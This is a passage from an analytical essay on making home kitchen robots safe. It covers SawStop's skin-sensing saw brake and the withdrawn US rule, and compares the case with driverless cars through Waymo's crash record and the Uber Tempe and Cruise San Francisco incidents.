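Cleaning is the weak point. A lock that holds the door shut until the danger has passed works well for a blade that stops in seconds, but 20 litres of frying oil could take several hours to cool. Staff won't wait that long, so the cell also needs a closed pipe to drain the hot oil into a covered tank.

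### SawStop: detecting skin at the blade

A table saw's user pushes wood by hand into a spinning blade that sticks up through the table. SawStop sells saws that let people work this close to the blade but stop it when it touches skin.

A SawStop table saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a human body absorbs part of it because the body stores charge. When the signal drops, the saw burns through a fuse that holds back a strong spring. The spring pushes an aluminium brake into the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The whole sequence takes less than 5 milliseconds, according to SawStop's *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) Safety Technology*. Replacing the brake takes about 90 seconds and costs $69, according to the University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, and the blade may need replacing too.

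The best public evidence is in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Commission staff pushed an artificial finger into a running SawStop blade at 1 m/s. In 11 tests, the saw's brake kept the cuts to between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep. The proposal would have allowed cuts up to 3.5 mm deep, because deeper ones are more likely to need complex treatment. The faster the hand is moving, the deeper the cut, so the brake may not prevent a serious injury when the saw throws the wood back and pulls a hand into the blade.

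SawStop also gave the Commission data on more than 7,000 activations, none with a severe injury. If that record is complete and every activation involved skin, it shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 contacts cause a severe injury. That is good enough for a sensor that only has to work when someone touches the blade, which is rare, though it would be a poor error rate for a model that judges the scene many times a minute. The Commission estimates that small bench saws cause about 560 medically treated blade injuries a year for every 100,000 saws. If 1 in 2,300 of those contacts still caused a severe injury, there would be roughly one a year for every 400,000 saws.

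The Commission more cautiously assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries. Users can switch it off, and a few injuries happen while the blade isn't running.

Removable guards have a weaker record. New US saws have had improved guards under a voluntary standard since 2010, yet emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021. Users often remove the guards to see the cut better or to make cuts the guards block. A one-year study found that the risk was about seven times as high on saws without the improved guards, but the Commission gave more weight to the long-term trend.

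### What happened to the US rule

People associated with SawStop petitioned for a mandatory rule in 2003. The Commission proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. It estimated that the rule would raise the price of a bench saw by as much as $285 to $700 and prevent about $3,150 in injury costs over the saw's ten-year life.

Opponents objected mainly to the price and the patents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) asked for a better estimate of licensing costs and the effect on small firms. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission objected to making manufacturers use one company's patented technology. The proposal set a maximum depth of cut and let manufacturers choose how to meet it, but they had little choice in practice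 because SawStop had used its patents to keep a Bosch saw off the US market, and the other alternative, from Felder, came on saws costing more than $25,000.

The Commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so SawStop's technology remains optional in the United States. To try again, the Commission would have to publish a new proposal. The withdrawal notice contains no new evidence about how well the brake works.

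### Would it work on wet food?

SawStop can make a dangerous tool much safer with a simple electrical measurement at the blade. The saw only needs to detect whether the blade is touching skin, so it doesn't have to understand the scene, such as whether a child is in the room. But the method depends on a clear electrical difference between skin and the material being cut, and wet food conducts electricity much as a finger does.

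SawStop warns that very green wood, or wood wet enough to spray a mist, can trigger the brake. For cutting such wood, it offers a bypass mode that turns the protection off. Oregon State University's *Table Saw Training* instead tells students not to cut wet wood on the saw.

Electric pruning shears have the same problem, since they cut living branches. INFACO's *Explanatory booklet DSES* describes shears that reopen when the blade touches a hand. Green wood can give nearly the same reading as a bare hand, and then the shears won't cut it. INFACO recommends conductive gloves, which strengthen the signal from the user. Another version connects the glove to the shears by cable and avoids false alarms from damp wood.

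Meat saws have to distinguish a hand from meat. Scott Automation's *BladeStop bandsaw* describes a saw that stops in under 10 milliseconds. The operator wears a belt tethered to the machine, which presumably makes the operator's body part of the detection circuit. Anuga FoodTec's *BladeStop safety bandsaws reduce the risk of serious injury* describes a second system, a camera that tracks the colour and movement of the operator's gloves and stops the blade before a hand reaches it. Scott Automation, which sells the saw, says that either system alone is "not safe enough". By 2025, more than 2,000 of these saws were in use, according to Food Engineering.

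Contact sensing can work with wet food if the machine is set up in advance for what the person is wearing. An employer can require belts and gloves, but households are unlikely to put them on every guest and toddler.

A designer could instead isolate the food electrically. The Commission's tests treat 50 picofarads as the lowest capacitance (ability to store charge) of a human body. By a rough calculation, a carrot on an insulated clamp has about 5 picofarads, so the difference might be detectable at the blade. Juice trickling from the carrot to a metal counter would connect them electrically and could make the carrot register as a person. Someone would have to test this with real food on a wet board.

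### Would it work on a robot's knife?

Stopping the knife should be easier than stopping a saw. The rim of a table-saw blade moves at around 50 m/s, while the knife in the rock-chopping experiment averaged about 0.1 m/s. At that speed, an arm braking at 5 m/s² would stop the knife in 1 mm. Keeping a cut within 3.5 mm would leave 2.5 mm of travel, or 25 milliseconds, for the arm to react. That is demanding, but it doesn't require a brake that destroys itself.

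A stopped knife can still cut someone, so a robot's knife would have to retract into a shroud as well as stop. SawStop's blade similarly drops out of reach below the table. Felder's saw uses electromagnets to pull its blade below the table when a hand comes close, before the hand touches it.

The mechanism also has to reset without new parts, because of false alarms. Slicing three carrots takes about 120 cuts, so if one cut in 1,000 triggered the system by mistake, there would be a false alarm about once every eight batches. If each one cost $69, the household would soon look for a way to bypass the system.

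### What redesign costs

Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids, supports the argument for specialised machines. In The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence*, he points out that a dishwasher is already a robot that has proved safe in the home, and that few people would want to replace it with a humanoid standing over the sink. The dishwasher keeps its hot water and moving arms behind a door, so it can work while a child plays in front of it.

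Velagapudi also says that humanoids are exciting because they can work in the world without people having to modify it. Needing special equipment reduces some of that advantage. A robot that can cut only with a docked knife can't slice a birthday cake at a friend's house, and a cutter, a new hob and a fryer add to what a family pays for the robot.

Enclosures also make cleaning harder. Someone has to take the blade out of a food processor to wash it, which exposes the edge again. A cartridge that goes into the dishwasher with its blade covered would help, provided water reaches the food stuck inside. Springs and shrouds also need to be cleaned, because dried carrot could hold a shroud open.

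The hardest problem is that ordinary knives and pans stay in the kitchen. A hand that can hold a spatula can usually hold a knife, so a robot with a safe cutter could still take a knife from a drawer unless the drawer is locked. A learned model could also stop the robot from picking up anything that looks like a knife. That only adds a restriction, but if the model mistakes a knife for a spatula, the robot will still pick up a bare blade.

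| Task | What redesign covers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing and grating | Cutting, in an enclosed machine | Washing the blade; food that doesn't fit |
| Boiling and simmering | Pan detection, timers and temperature limits | Carrying and draining hot pans |
| Deep frying | The whole cycle, in a separated cell | Changing the oil; too bulky for most homes |
| Washing up | Most dishes, in a dishwasher | Loading sharp knives; burnt pans |
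| Scrubbing | Pushing force, with a spring mount | Keeping heads away from the sink |
| Carving a roast or boning a chicken | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Redesign works best for repetitive jobs on food of a predictable size, which probably account for most household chopping. It is least useful for jobs like boning a chicken, where the blade has to follow a varying shape. A learned model would help most with these jobs, but the blade would be just as dangerous if the model missed a hand. Until a robot can do them behind a guard, a household can leave them to a person or buy chicken already boned.

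## Automated driving, where safety already rests on learned perception

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. No certified limit makes a collision with one of these cars tolerable, and the cars rely on learned models to detect people and predict where they will go.

A limit on contact force can't help, because no useful driving speed is low enough to meet it. By the spring model used earlier for robot arms, a hard object much heavier than a person's head reaches the 65 N limit for contact with the face at 11 cm/s, less than a tenth of walking pace.

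A car can't rely on keeping its distance from people either. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 7 m/s² takes 1.8 s and about 11 m to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m. Under the separation rule for robots, the car would have to slow down for anyone on the pavement within 2.9 m of its path, so it would hardly move on a busy street. Driving is possible only on the assumption that most of these people will stay on the pavement, and a learned model has to pick out the ones who won't. A car in traffic therefore always operates under a relaxed limit, while a robot arm can switch between a relaxed limit and a tight one.

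### What takes the place of a limit

Developers first restrict where and when the car can drive itself. They call these restrictions its operational design domain. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives an example in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death described below. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow.

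A restricted operating domain helps only if engineers design for what foreseeably happens inside it. Uber's fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times, and its staff routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software made no allowance for them.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with the missed detections on working hardware that PFHd leaves out. The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a detector overlooks someone in a dark coat. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or exclude those conditions from the ones it may operate in. The hardest hazards are the ones nobody has thought of, which developers search for through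 test driving and simulation.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. For example, the claim that a car yields to people who cross away from crosswalks would need evidence that it detects them at night, predicts their path and brakes in time. After launch, the developer also has to keep measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold. But UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so two developers could both follow it and release cars that differ greatly in safety. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, checks each new software release against its own acceptance criteria and sets out the evidence in a safety case.

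Most developers also combine several kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shapes with laser light and works in the dark, radar measures speed even in rain, and cameras pick up colour and detail. Using several kinds protects well against a blinded sensor, but less well against a wrong interpretation, because the same software usually combines the signals and decides what the object is.

Some developers add a rule-based check on the car's plans. The best-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

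d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The car might still accelerate at a during the response time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes no harder than B.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 m. If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this gap provably can't run into the one ahead. The rule limits what the planner may do, but it gets u, the speed of the car ahead, from the perception system and can't correct that system's errors. If the model mistakes a stationary car for one moving at 15 m/s, the rule allows a gap of 26 m when about 40 m is necessary. If the model misses the car altogether, the rule isn't applied to it.

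### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to data the company released in September (Waymo, 2026). The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are derived from Waymo's published differences, and the 95% intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exact.

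| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports required by a federal order, and human drivers' crashes using police records from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

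The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that injured someone were 96% less common than with human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

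Waymo researchers contributed to that paper, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

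The reduction in crashes varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90%. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because the IIHS also counted minor crashes and stopped at 2024, but the gap shows that the measured reduction depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

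Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, since a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when empty cars are excluded, so they explain about 42% of that gap. Raising Waymo's injury rate by the same ratio, 28 to 44, would still leave it roughly 72% below the human rate. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of crashes with airbag deployment is also 82% below the human rate.

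The companies write the crash descriptions, which is harder to correct for. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. The recorded contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, but had people read them. Waymo's main comparisons depend less on the descriptions because the federal form has separate fields for injuries and airbags.

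The record is also limited in what it covers. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a separate finding on deaths, and none of its cities gets much snow. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible claims data on causes and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

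Comparing this record with robot safety requirements means converting miles to hours. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, more than four times the three million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate PL d by testing. Three serious crashes in that time is about 0.2 per million hours, which is within the PL d band, while 183 injury crashes is about 13 per million hours, which is within the PL a band. Neither rate is a PFHd, because many of the crashes were other drivers' fault and dangerous failures that hurt nobody aren't counted. But Waymo has measured its rate on real streets, which almost no other maker of a learned safety function has done.

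### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. The timeline below comes from the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
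|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
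| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car was about 107 m away when its radar first detected her, and it needed less than 30 m to stop. The software failed to use the extra distance because each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also assumed that an unknown object would stay still. Under the ageing rule described earlier, doubt about an object instead widens the margin around it.

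Hard braking would still have helped 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph, and the energy by four-fifths. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing, and the software didn't alert the driver when the delay began. Another setting also ruled out such braking by limiting how quickly it could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. And if full braking couldn't prevent a crash, the software didn't use it to make the crash less severe.

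The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Britain's Thatcham Research, the car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

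In the simulation, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The factory system's main advantage was that it braked immediately.

Engineers, not the learned model, switched off the factory braking for every trip. This still had the effect of an override, because a complex learned system displaced a simpler one that could have acted when the learned system failed. The factory braking wasn't a certified limit like those on robots, and it also relied on a camera and radar to recognise people. But it didn't share Uber's classification software, so the changing labels would not have affected it.

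Uber later resolved the conflict that had justified disabling automatic braking. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system takes priority, which let the two run together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph.

Before the crash, Uber relied on the driver instead. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. This driver's phone was streaming a television show, and the driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

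### The pull-over in San Francisco

In the second case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman with his or her car and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human-driven car was in the next lane, one car length ahead of the taxi, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

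A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m) and causing severe injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where she was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was.

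Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. But whether the taxi pulled over or stayed put depended on how its software interpreted the impact, and the impact had left the woman where she was hard to detect. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting someone low on the ground.

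The same choice arises after a robot arm hits something. The slow retreat suggested earlier for a trapped hand only retraces the arm's path, so it doesn't depend on identifying what the arm hit. A robot that carried its pan to a trivet after a bump could repeat Cruise's mistake.

Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped, and left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise acknowledges that the omission was part of the reason. Most of the public account comes from reports that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, based a separate analysis on the same documents, so it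 isn't independent evidence of what happened. The technical explanation is better supported, because Cruise's recall filing describes the same defect.

### From the street to the kitchen

Cars and home robots differ in most of the things that make the driving evidence convincing.

| | Driverless taxis | Home robots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Waymo publishes miles and crashes | No comparable public record |
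| Scenes | Mapped streets with lanes and traffic rules | A different layout in every home, with drawers, pets and children on the floor |
| Oversight | Trained staff, remote assistance and a managed fleet | The household, sometimes with a remote operator |
| Incident reports | A federal order requires companies to report crashes | Apparently no duty to report each injury or near miss |
| Permission to operate | California can suspend a permit | Usually none beyond the rules for selling the product |
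| Slow, safe fallback | Rarely available in traffic | Available for many tasks, but not with hot oil |

Some of these gaps could close. A thousand home robots working two hours a day would need almost 19 years to match Waymo's 13.6 million hours, but 10,000 would need less than two. Makers would also have to learn about the injuries. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, whereas a household may never mention that the robot bruised a child's arm. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded it, but similar records from a home robot would include video of the family in its kitchen.

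Driving is in some ways harder to make safe than kitchen work, since closing speeds are much higher and every mistake involves a heavy vehicle. But traffic rules make people more predictable. Pedestrians mostly stay on the pavement, while a cook and a robot sharing a counter reach for the same things. Waymo's detection rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for a robot whose camera is half a metre from someone's hands.

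Trained oversight is also less of an advantage than it appears. Waymo's record comes from cars with nobody at the wheel. Uber's driver had completed a three-week course and driven the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode, but still failed to supervise the car properly. If a paid driver's supervision can lapse like this, a parent who is also making dinner can hardly be the main protection against a robot's knife.

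The last row of the table matters most for the argument. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, which is the right comparison for a taxi because the passenger would otherwise ride with a human driver. A kitchen robot could instead do the same job slowly within certified limits, or with an enclosed cutter. A model that loosens those limits has to be worth its risk compared with that slower robot, so being safer than a careless person isn't enough. Comparing the robot with a person becomes fairer for jobs that no guarded machine can do, such as boning a chicken, although the robot puts other people at risk, while a cook mostly risks their own fingers.

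Supporters of learned judgment can fairly cite Waymo as evidence that a learned system can take on a serious safety responsibility. Waymo's cars do so every day, without a performance level for their perception, and their measured safety results are much better than those of the drivers they replace. A robot maker could follow the same approach by restricting its machine to one mapped counter, publishing its hours and injuries, and widening the domain only as the record grows.

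However, sceptics are right that Waymo's record doesn't transfer to other developers. Uber and Cruise also combined several kinds of sensor with learned software and chosen routes, but didn't match that record. Waymo's project started in 2009 and didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020. Its success also doesn't show that removing a working protection is safe, because its cars never had a low-force limit to remove.

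After the Tempe crash, Uber kept its learned driving software and left the car's factory braking switched on beneath it, which required a new radar frequency and a rule for which system had priority. A robot maker can apply the same fix more easily. A certified controller can hold a kitchen robot's arm to 250 mm/s whatever the learned model outputs, and at that speed the robot can still wipe a counter or load a dishwasher.
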